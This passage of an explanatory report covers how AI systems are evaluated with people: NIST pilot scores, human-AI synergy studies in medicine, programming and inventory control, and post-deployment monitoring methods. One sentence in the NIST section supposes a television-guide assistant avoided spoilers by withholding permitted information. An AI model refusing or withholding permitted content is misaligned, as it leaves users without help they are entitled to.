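Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. NIST (2025) combined these with the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, and published three examples:

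| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because they did different tasks. But the results show why one kind of test isn't enough, since a different kind gave the worst score for each application. Fixed prompts alone would have found almost nothing wrong with the trip planner. The overall score in each example equals the worst of the three test scores. That is cautious, but under such a rule, adding another kind of test can't lower an application's risk score.

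The testers' opinions could not replace the annotators' judgments, because the two differed. In field testing, testers rated the trip planner and the meal planner more favourably than the annotators did, and the television guide less favourably (5.00 against 3.58). The guide's testers reported no spoilers but gave it poor marks for helpfulness and completeness. It may have avoided spoilers by saying too little, and NIST also counts withholding permitted information as breaking the rules.

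The pilot's field test had a narrower purpose than a randomised trial. The instructions to testers describe no condition without AI, so the results can't show whether people plan better meals with an application than with a cookbook. In its description of the programme, NIST envisages field tests with several thousand people under test or control conditions, which could answer such questions. The spoiler task is a proxy for protecting private or dangerous information, so its construct validity depends on whether an application that keeps a plot secret would also protect a medical record. NIST lists a manual, dated September 18, 2026, for planning evaluations of this kind.

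### Simulated users

A cheaper option is to have a language model play the user. Researchers can then repeat a test overnight, without participants dropping out or secretly consulting another chatbot. Some benchmarks already do this. For example, tau2-bench simulates airline and shop customers.

One interviewee suggested to Paskov and colleagues that teams use AI agents in pilot studies to find tasks that break easily or that participants could solve by an unintended shortcut, before paying any people. Paskov and colleagues consider agents a complement to human participants because agents may not behave as people do, and Kulveit and colleagues have similar doubts. These are judgments rather than measurements, so a team that wants to rely on simulated users has to check whether they behave like people on its own task.

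The check of simulated participants against real ones should cover the difference between the options being compared, as well as the average score. Suppose simulated radiologists get 92% right with one tool and 94% with another, while real ones get 89% and 86%. The simulated scores are 3 points too high for the first tool and 8 points too high for the second, which makes the second tool look better when the first is. If they had been 8 points too high for both, the average error would have been larger, but the first tool would still have ranked higher.

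A team can also use a sample of real users to correct the simulated result, as an evaluator uses a sample of human ratings to correct a model judge. If simulated users gain 9 points from a tool, and a random sample of real users gains 5 points less than simulated users do on the same tasks, the corrected estimate is a gain of 4 points. The precision of this estimate depends largely on the number of real users, and the correction may no longer hold after an update to the tool or to the model that simulates users.

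Simulated users are probably least suitable for measuring synergy, which depends on people and the AI making different mistakes. If a simulated radiologist is built on a model similar to the tool's, it may miss the same faint shadows, and the test would then understate how many of the tool's errors a real radiologist would catch.

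## What studies of people working with AI have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results differed greatly between tasks, and most of the experiments gave participants little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong.

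### A review of 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for papers from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported how well people performed alone, how well the AI performed alone and how well they performed together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These papers covered 106 experiments, which produced 370 effects because many of them tested several versions of an AI system or measured performance in several ways.

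The experiments used different scales, such as accuracy, error and quality. To combine them, the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the usual effect size d with a correction for small samples:

g = [1 − 3 / (4N − 9)] · (joint average − baseline average) / standard deviation.

N is the total number of participants in both groups. Suppose 20 radiologists with the X-ray tool average 88% and 20 without it average 85%, with a standard deviation of 6 points in each group. The difference is half a standard deviation, which the correction reduces to a g of 0.49. If the standard deviation were 12 points, the same 3-point gain would give a g of only about 0.25, so g doesn't show how many more patients get the right diagnosis.

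Compared with people alone, the joint results had an average g of 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. Compared with the better of the two, the average was −0.23, so there was no synergy. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points more than people alone and 2.3 points less than the better of the two. The second comparison varied with the task and with who was better alone:

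| Experiments | g against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The augmentation figure is probably somewhat too high. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that researchers were more likely to publish a study if people did better with AI than without it. They found no such signs for synergy.

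The synergy figure may also be slightly too low because its baseline is the better of two measured averages, and the better one is more likely to have been helped by chance. Suppose people and AI are both truly right 80% of the time, and each measurement has a standard error of 2 points. The higher measurement will average about 81%, so a team that is also right 80% of the time will seem to have lost a point. This matters only when people and AI perform about equally well, so it can't explain the large losses where the AI was clearly better.

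The results for creative tasks are promising, but only 34 of the 370 effects came from such tasks. The difference between creative tasks and decision tasks was statistically significant, but the gain on creative tasks was not. The review also covers little of how people use language models today, because its search ended in mid-2023.

### Why it matters who is better alone

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast well because both had the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

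| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The results fit this explanation. For the reviews, participants could have reached 69% by randomly accepting 78% of the AI's answers that conflicted with their own, since 55 + 0.78 · (73 − 55) is about 69. For the birds, accepting answers at random can't give more than 81%, so participants must have told many of the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

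The X-ray tool is right in 90% of cases and the hospital's reader in 85%, so this example is closer to the reviews than to the birds. If the average result held, a reader using the tool would be right in more than 85% of cases but less than 90%. The first invented reader, who reached 89%, fits that prediction. The second, who reached 94%, would be unusual but not impossible, because results vary far more between experiments than chance would explain.

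In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned each part of the work beforehand to the person or the AI, whichever was better at it. Their average g was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing work this way remains largely untested.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Developers often add explanations or confidence scores to help people judge an AI system's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, think the experiments gave explanations little chance to work. They reviewed the same 74 papers and found that the typical study had one session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the papers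 had any conditions with such feedback.

They then compared the effects from conditions with and without feedback. The intervals below are credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| Conditions | Effects | g against the better of the two | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
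| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| AI explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

A plausible reason is that people need feedback to learn when an explanation is reliable. If the X-ray tool outlines the shadow behind each flag, a reader who later learns the diagnoses may notice that outlines near an enlarged heart are usually false alarms. Without the diagnoses, a neat outline may only make a wrong flag more convincing. Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback changed synergy when the AI gave no explanations.

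This evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned feedback to some participants and not others, so the studies with feedback may differ in other ways. For example, researchers may prefer to give feedback on tasks with clear answers, which may also be easier to learn. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis 12 times to account for study characteristics recorded in the original review. The direction of the effects stayed the same, but unrecorded characteristics could still explain them. The positive result with explanations comes from only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero.

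Most of the studies reported only average performance over the whole session. If participants improved along the way, their later results would have been better than that average. Berger and colleagues could check this in three studies that had published results for each case. Participants learned to follow an AI that outperformed them only when they had useful information to learn from.

The analysis weakens the claim that people can't achieve synergy when the AI is better, but the original result still describes the studies. It also describes many workplaces, since radiologists, for example, rarely learn soon afterwards whether they were right. A hospital could come closer to the missing experiment by showing its radiologists the later CT scans alongside the tool's flags and measuring whether they improve.

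### Doctors reading images

More recent clinical data show the same pattern as the review. The six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed come from two studies in which clinicians judged cases with and without AI. The data contain 8,723 reads, each of which is one clinician's judgment of one case. The clinicians and the AI gave probabilities, and the score for each was 1 − (p − y)², the Brier score reversed so that higher is better. The table gives the gains in thousandths, with standard errors in brackets. Designs 2 and 3 are different versions of the chest X-ray experiment.

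| Setting | Reads | Gain over the clinician alone | Gain over the AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, no patient history | 1,980 | +5.6 (2.6) | −17.5 (5.5) |
| Chest X-ray, design 2, with history | 1,977 | +2.4 (3.1) | −14.3 (6.3) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, no history | 875 | +18.5 (7.3) | −24.6 (9.1) |
| Chest X-ray, design 3, with history | 875 | +10.6 (7.6) | −15.7 (7.3) |
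| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +83.6 (10.7) | −20.6 (10.8) |
| Melanoma, AI with explanations | 1,508 | +71.3 (10.7) | −32.8 (10.8) |

In all six settings, clinicians using AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. In two of the settings, the gain from using AI could easily be due to chance. A company that compared only clinicians with and without AI could truthfully advertise an improvement in all six.

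The differences for chest X-rays are small. The first row's gap between assisted clinicians and the AI is about the same as the 17.6 thousandths a clinician would lose by putting a healthy patient's risk at 24% instead of 20%. The melanoma gain of 83.6 thousandths is about what a clinician would gain by lowering a healthy patient's risk estimate from 35% to 20%. Explanations did not appear to help in the melanoma study.

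The score may also favour the AI, because it penalises poor calibration and clinicians don't usually state diagnoses as percentages. A comparison of treatment decisions might therefore give a different result. Some clinicians saw the same case more than once, so they may have remembered it.

### A trial in breast cancer screening

A field trial can show whether an arrangement improves care even if it doesn't establish synergy. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, the system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and helped them detect suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's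 main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether screening with AI was non-inferior, meaning no more than 20% worse, a margin fixed beforehand. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so screening with AI met the non-inferiority criterion. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial does not show that AI reduces interval cancers. AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload, so it would still be useful to a screening programme even if its results were no better.

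The higher sensitivity (p = 0.031) is harder to interpret. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers that screening found, divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without it, while there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. Most of the 80 or so additional cancers found were therefore not matched by a reduction in interval cancers. Some of them would probably have been found at the next screening, when treatment might have been harder, and some might never have harmed the patient. Sensitivity was also higher for invasive cancers, so at least part of the gain is more likely to matter to patients.

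No group in the trial had its mammograms read by AI alone, so its results don't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. That doesn't matter for a programme choosing between this arrangement and double reading. The trial is better evidence for that decision than the reader studies because it followed what happened to the women, not only what radiologists concluded from a set of images.

### Members of the public asking for medical advice

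Doctors who read images see the same image as the AI, but a patient who consults a chatbot has to describe the problem first. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested 1,298 people in the UK on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to identify the underlying condition and choose what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group without one.

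Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026), participants who asked AI made no better decisions than those who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search. Bean and colleagues go further in their own summary, advising people that they are better off with online searches or their own judgment.

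The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) attributes the risk to the models' tendency to give inaccurate and inconsistent information. The way people use the models could also contribute. An exam question contains the symptoms that matter, usually in medical terms, but a patient may mention a headache and forget a stiff neck. A high exam score shows that a model can use information someone else has selected, but it is weak evidence that the model will ask for what is missing or that the patient will recognise the best of several suggestions.

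Participants were also acting out written scenarios, so they couldn't notice a symptom in their own bodies that the text left out. All three models are now old. Newer models may well give more accurate answers and ask better questions, but higher exam scores would not be good evidence that patients benefit, because the three older models already did well on exams.

### Software developers

METR, the non-profit behind the time-horizon measurements, has run two randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers. In both, experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The first trial, in early 2025, had 16 developers and 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Both the developers and outside experts had expected AI to save time, so their predictions would have been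 a poor substitute for the trial.

METR (2026) has published the results of the second trial, which began in August 2025. It had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task when they could use AI | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

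A negative number means the work took less time. The change among the returning developers is large, and the two intervals barely overlap. But both intervals from the second trial include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made both problems worse.

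The tasks that developers hold back are likely to be the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developer submits only half of the 30, the measured average falls to 14.7%, and if the developer submits none of them, it falls to 5%. Randomising the submitted tasks can't correct this, because the missing tasks never enter the trial.

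Further problems arose after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken, since they did other work while they waited. Some reported that the quality of their code differed between the two conditions, so a task might take the same time with or without AI but produce better or worse software.

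METR believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence for how much. That seems right. The first trial remains good evidence about 16 developers and the tools of early 2025, but it no longer supports the general claim that AI slows programmers down. Neither trial shows whether there was synergy, because neither tested AI alone on the same tasks.

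*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 skilled programmers and five language models on a coding benchmark, separately and together. On average, AI alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with AI solved 31.11%.

However, the benchmark's creators chose the tasks to make this likely. They kept a type of task only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 examples and several leading models each solved at most one of ten. They added vague requirements, diagrams and old code with little documentation to make the tasks difficult for AI. Repetitive work and unfamiliar programming interfaces made the tasks slow for people, and the scoring rewarded speed. The near-zero result for AI alone is therefore mostly due to how the tasks were selected.

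The 12-point gain over people alone is more informative, although the tasks were also meant to favour people who used AI. The experiment shows that synergy is possible in programming, but not how often ordinary programming work resembles these tasks. Luo and colleagues report that the decisive idea sometimes came from the person and sometimes from the AI. The result could also become outdated quickly, because a newer model that can interpret the diagrams and vague requirements might solve many of the tasks alone.

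### Ordering stock for a shop

Researchers have also found synergy without deliberately choosing a task that AI cannot do. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 participants in a classroom play games in which they ordered stock for a shop over many periods, earning profit on sales but paying for unsold goods. Each participant was to play three games, based on real sales data, with a different kind of help in each. All three kinds of help included a conventional ordering algorithm.

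| Who decides | Average score for profit |
| --- | --- |
| Algorithm alone | 0.376 |
| Language model, with the algorithm's advice | 0.482 |
| Person, with the algorithm's advice | 0.466 |
| Person, with the language model's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who had the language model's advice earned about 10% more than the better of the two alternatives, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). Their advantage came partly from noticing what the model had missed. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the algorithm kept counting them as stock on the way. The model sometimes repeated this mistake, and participants corrected it by ordering more. In the last row, people who could only give occasional guidance did no better than the model without them, which suggests that it also matters when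 people step in.

An average can show synergy even if nobody working with the AI scores higher than both the AI alone and themselves alone. Suppose one person scores 40 alone, another scores 60, and the AI scores 50. The weaker person then copies the AI and scores 50, while the stronger one ignores it and still scores 60. Their average is now 55, higher than the AI's score and their average without it, both 50.

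Baek and colleagues tried to rule this out. They couldn't observe the same person playing the same game both with and without the model, so they compared the spread of scores between groups. Let F(t) be the share of people whose score would be t or less if each relied on the better of themselves and the AI, and G(t) the share who score t or less when working with it. Then

share of people who benefit ≥ the largest value of F(t) − G(t).

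If 70% of people would score at most 0.5 without joint work and only 40% score that low with it, at least 30% must have benefited. In the three games, this minimum was 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%.

The two smaller figures are weak evidence, because chance alone makes the largest gap positive. Two groups of 21 people, about the size of the groups here, would show a gap of about 17 percentage points on average even if they came from the same population, but a gap of 60 points would be very unlikely. The average individual gains support the same reading, since only the gain in the first game was clearly above zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence of synergy on average, and of individual benefit in one of the three games.

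The person working "alone" also had the algorithm's advice. This is realistic for a company that already uses such software, but it doesn't show what a person would have done without the advice. The participants were playing a voluntary classroom game, and experienced stock managers might use the advice differently.

### Would stronger AI make these studies unnecessary?

When the AI alone did better than the person alone, adding the person lowered the AI's result by about half a standard deviation. AI systems have improved a great deal since most of these experiments and now do better than people at many more tasks. An evaluator might therefore conclude that studies with people are no longer worth running, and that testers should measure the AI by itself and let it work without a person.

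The argument is strong for tasks that AI can do alone, where the input is complete and someone can check the answer, such as recognising birds in photographs. In the old experiment, people who were right 81% of the time had much to add to an AI that was right 73% of the time, but they would have far less to add to one that was right 99% of the time. Testing the AI alone would then provide most of the evidence needed. A study with people would still be useful where a person might catch rare but very serious errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also consider this a reason to keep people involved.

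Many tasks are not like this, because the result depends on what people do before or after the AI answers. For a patient who asks a chatbot for advice, a simple model is

P(good decision) = P(patient supplies the key facts) · P(answer is right, given those facts) · P(patient follows a right answer).

Suppose a chatbot gets the key facts from 70% of patients, gives the right advice in 95% of those cases, and 80% of the patients who get the right advice follow it. Then 53% of patients make a good decision by following its advice. If the model were always right when it had the facts, this would rise only to 56%. Getting the key facts from 90% of patients would raise it to 68%, even if the advice were no more accurate. A stronger model might get those facts by asking better questions, and might persuade more patients to follow good advice. But an exam that supplies all the facts measures only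 whether the model gives the right advice when it has them, so someone still has to observe patients using the model.

Software developers also choose their tasks, and METR found that those who had AI agents attempted different kinds of work, which relied more on what AI does well. A benchmark with fixed tasks can't measure that change. The study became harder to run as AI improved, because it was harder to find developers who would work without it, but its question remained just as relevant. A company deciding how many programmers to hire needs to know what its staff accomplish with AI, and a list of tasks that AI can finish alone is only part of that information.

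In medicine, people usually act on an AI system's answer. A mammography system that detects more cancers helps only if radiologists call the right women back and earlier treatment benefits them. The MASAI trial could measure interval cancers because it covered the whole process. It compared AI-assisted reading with double reading. If a later system were accurate enough to read mammograms alone, the comparison would be between AI alone and AI-assisted reading, but patients would still have to attend the follow-up examination.

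Kulveit and colleagues point out that even self-driving cars, which need thorough testing on their own, operate among human drivers while people monitor the fleet. They also cite a 2026 report in which Anthropic automatically classified how people use its models. Anthropic classified 52% of tasks as people working with the AI in ways that augmented them, up from 47% in 2025. These figures cover one company's users and rely on its own classification, but they don't suggest that joint work was disappearing as the models improved.

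The objection is a better reason to doubt old results than to avoid new studies. Findings about GPT-4o or the coding tools of early 2025 may not apply to current systems, and a trial with people can take so long that a newer model is released before the results are ready. An organisation can save effort by first testing the AI alone on complete inputs. If the AI fails, a study with people may not be worth running, except for tasks where a person is likely to correct its mistakes. If it succeeds, the study can focus on what the first test left out, such as whether patients mention the right symptoms or radiologists accept the right flags.

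## Checking validity and reliability after deployment

A test result describes one version of a system, used by particular people on particular cases. All of these change after deployment. The hospital buys new scanners, sees different patients and hires radiologists who were not in the study. The company updates the tool, and what users have learned about its errors can stop being true. People also come to rely on the tool differently. A radiologist who studied every flag in the first month may accept flags at a glance after a year, or ignore them after a run of false alarms. The hospital's claim covers two years, so a test before purchase supports only the beginning of that period. NIST notes that people often assess the validity and reliability of systems already in use by ongoing testing or monitoring.

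### A threshold that went out of date

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a test of Google's mammography system at 12 London breast screening sites over the winter of 2023–24. The system read 9,266 women's mammograms without influencing their care. The researchers, some of them from Google, had used data from 2016 to set the alert threshold for each of the two screening services. After about two weeks, they compared how many women the system and the first human reader would have recalled for further tests, and then raised the threshold.

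| Share of women recalled | Service 1 | Service 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First reader, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was for the AI to recall at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. It met this target at service 1 but not at service 2. The system still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, so the problem was mainly the threshold. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes. In the older data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner model and 6.3% of women imaged on an older model by the same manufacturer. Human readers had also become more cautious about recalling healthy women, and the mix of cases had changed.

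The researchers noticed the problem quickly because it was large and because counting recalls doesn't require knowing who has cancer. But the recall rate is a limited measure because it ignores who has cancer. Raising the threshold always lowers it, even if the system then misses more cancers.

### A monitoring procedure

NIST's guidance on monitoring is at an early stage. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers for a NIST report that sorts monitoring into six kinds:

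- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service running consistently?)
- human factors
- security
- compliance
- large-scale impacts

The report is mostly a catalogue of problems. Workshop participants asked for performance baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but the report doesn't explain how to calculate either. A hospital could nevertheless put together a workable procedure from standard methods:

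1. Log every case: the image, the scanner and its software, the tool's version and threshold, its score, and the radiologist's conclusion.
2. Each week, compare the inputs with the conditions of the original test. Warning signs include images from an unlisted scanner, or a growing share of portable images.
3. Have a panel diagnose a random sample of cases, including ones the tool did not flag.
4. Set alarm limits before the first results come in.
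5. Name a person, and a deputy, who can restrict the tool or switch it off.

The log also lets the hospital run a new version on old cases before switching to it. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, 2026) compared two versions of one commercial product on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. But logs create a privacy risk, because times and other details can identify a person even without a name.

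Comparing inputs gives the earliest warning because it needs no diagnoses, but it can mislead. The inputs may change without affecting accuracy, and a new disease that looks like an old one may leave them almost unchanged.

The last step is easy to neglect. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" People can usually dispute an alarm, because a bad week can be chance, and the company will probably want to wait for more data. The hospital has already committed to going back to reading images in order of arrival if a quarter's results are bad. After a weekly alarm, the named person could start with a milder step, such as excluding the images from one scanner while the panel investigates.

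### How long an alarm takes

Suppose five hospitals use the tool and together see about 960 eligible patients a week. The panel checks a random 200 of them, and the expected error rate p is 10%. Factories have long set alarm limits at three standard errors above the expected rate, which here gives

limit = p + 3 · √[p(1 − p) / n] = 0.10 + 3 · √(0.10 · 0.90 / 200) = 16.4%.

The alarm therefore sounds when the panel finds 33 or more errors in a week. If the tool has not changed, this happens by chance about once in 340 weeks.

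Now suppose the true error rate rises to 15%. The panel will find 30 errors in an average week, which is still below the limit, and the alarm will sound in only about three weeks out of ten. Detection takes a little over three weeks on average, and there is a 6% chance that eight weeks pass without an alarm. In three weeks, the tool makes nearly 150 more errors than expected across the five hospitals. Larger samples shorten the wait:

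| Cases checked per week | Alarm limit | Chance of an alarm in a week, if the true rate is 15% | Average weeks to detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 22.7% | 6% | 16 |
| 200 | 16.4% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 400 | 14.5% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 800 | 13.2% | 92% | 1.1 |

A single hospital with 190 eligible patients a week could not check 200 even if the panel read every image. Lowering the limit to two standard errors requires no extra reading and would catch the 15% rate in about six weeks out of ten. But each measure would also produce a false alarm about every 37 weeks. A hospital that tracked 20 independent measures would get one roughly every two weeks, and staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

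A cumulative chart makes better use of the same sample because it remembers earlier weeks. With xₜ as the number of errors in week t, the evaluator keeps a running total

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 25),

and sounds the alarm when it reaches 9. The 25 is halfway between the 20 errors expected at a 10% error rate and the 30 expected at 15%. Three weeks with 28, 30 and 31 errors would not trigger the weekly alarm, but they bring the total to 3, then 8, then 14, so this alarm sounds in the third week. It has about the same rate of false alarms as the weekly limit and detects a 15% error rate in about two and a half weeks on average. The advantage is greater for small changes. If the true rate rose to only 12%, the weekly limit would take about 27 weeks to detect it, and a cumulative chart tuned to a change of that size about ten.

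A local problem may not show up on either chart, since a rise to 35% at one of five equally busy hospitals would bring the combined rate to only 15%. An increase in missed patients is also hard to see in the overall error rate, because the weekly sample contains about 20 patients with pneumonia and a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 75% would add only three errors a week. The hospitals should therefore chart sensitivity separately and have the panel check more of the cases likely to be pneumonia, with the usual correction for unequal sampling.

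### Outcomes that arrive late or never

The calculation assumes that the panel can settle each diagnosis within the week. If the hospitals had to wait four weeks for patients' final diagnoses, detecting the 15% error rate would take more than seven weeks. In breast screening, the wait is years. Kelly and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 91.3% for the AI on their older data when they counted only the cancers that screening had found. The AI's sensitivity fell to 54.1% when they followed women for 39 months and added the cancers found between screenings or at the next one. The first human reader's sensitivity on this fuller count was 43.7%. Some of the later cancers may not have been visible on the first mammogram, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the AI overlooked 46% of detectable cancers. But a screening service that monitored only the early results would have seen the 91.3% and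 been unable to tell how many cancers were missing from the count.

The early figure is high mainly because of selection. A screening service finds a cancer at once only if its readers recall the woman, so the cancers known early are those that human readers could see. When the AI's decision determines who gets further tests, this selection can hide a serious decline in the AI's performance. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and doctors order a CT scan for everyone the X-ray tool flags but for only one in ten of the others.

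| | Tool working as expected | Tool after a decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ill patients flagged, all confirmed by CT | 90 | 70 |
| Ill patients missed | 10 | 30 |
| Missed patients whom a CT later finds | 1 | 3 |
| Sensitivity calculated from known cases | 99% | 96% |
| True sensitivity | 90% | 70% |

If the hospital chose one in ten unflagged patients for CT at random, it could estimate the true figures by counting each pneumonia found among them as ten. This correction fails if doctors choose patients because they look ill. Instead, a panel could read a random sample of unflagged images, which avoids the problem without exposing anyone to an unnecessary scan but misses pneumonias visible only on CT. Similarly, an employer that rejects applicants with low scores can't learn how long such applicants would stay unless it hires a few of them at random.

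Quicker substitutes have their own faults. The hospital can measure daily how often radiologists agree with the tool, but agreement also rises if they start copying the tool's answers. Asking users for feedback works poorly too. A participant in one of the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

### Whether users lose their skill

A hospital that relies on its staff to catch the tool's errors also has to know whether they can still do so. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. After its introduction, the centres used the system on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI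 in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer.

| | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

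The rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Both rates in the last two rows are below the original one, so comparing only those two rows would miss the fall and suggest that AI helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because their control groups were doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. Here, though, the 3-point difference between AI on and AI off could easily be due to chance.

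The study does not establish that AI caused the fall. No centre went without AI for comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, considers the heavier workload a possible explanation (Science Media Centre España, 2025). The centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which is what would happen if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

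Even if AI was the cause, "loss of skill" may be the wrong description. The researchers argue that doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. By the same reasoning, they are less likely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers also propose reduced attention, which fits the short period better and might be easier to reverse.

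The result is still a good reason to measure unaided performance before introducing a system, since nobody can reconstruct that baseline later. Afterwards, the hospital can switch the tool off on randomly chosen days and compare performance on those days with the baseline, ideally also tracking another hospital that doesn't have the tool. This will take time, because the hospital needs about 820 colonoscopies in each period for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%.

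### Why incident counts do not measure performance

Regulators and companies also collect reports of things that went wrong. These are cheaper than a panel, and they look like a measure of reliability. But

reported incidents = amount of use · failures per unit of use · share of failures that someone reports,

and only the second factor describes how well the system works. If reports about the X-ray tool double from 12 to 24 in a quarter, the tool may have got worse, the hospital may have X-rayed twice as many patients, or a manager may have reminded staff to file reports.

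Lin and colleagues analyse this problem in automated driving. Besides California's disengagement counts, the United States has a national register of crashes that certain companies must report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The register includes unverified and duplicate reports, some companies have better access to crash information than others, and the counts are not adjusted for distance driven. Suppose company A reports 20 crashes in 10 million miles and company B reports 8 in 2 million. A has more crashes but half the rate, 2 per million miles against 4. If A learns of only a quarter of its crashes and B learns of all of them, the true rates are 8 and 4, and B is safer. That conclusion could change if A drives in city traffic and B on motorways.

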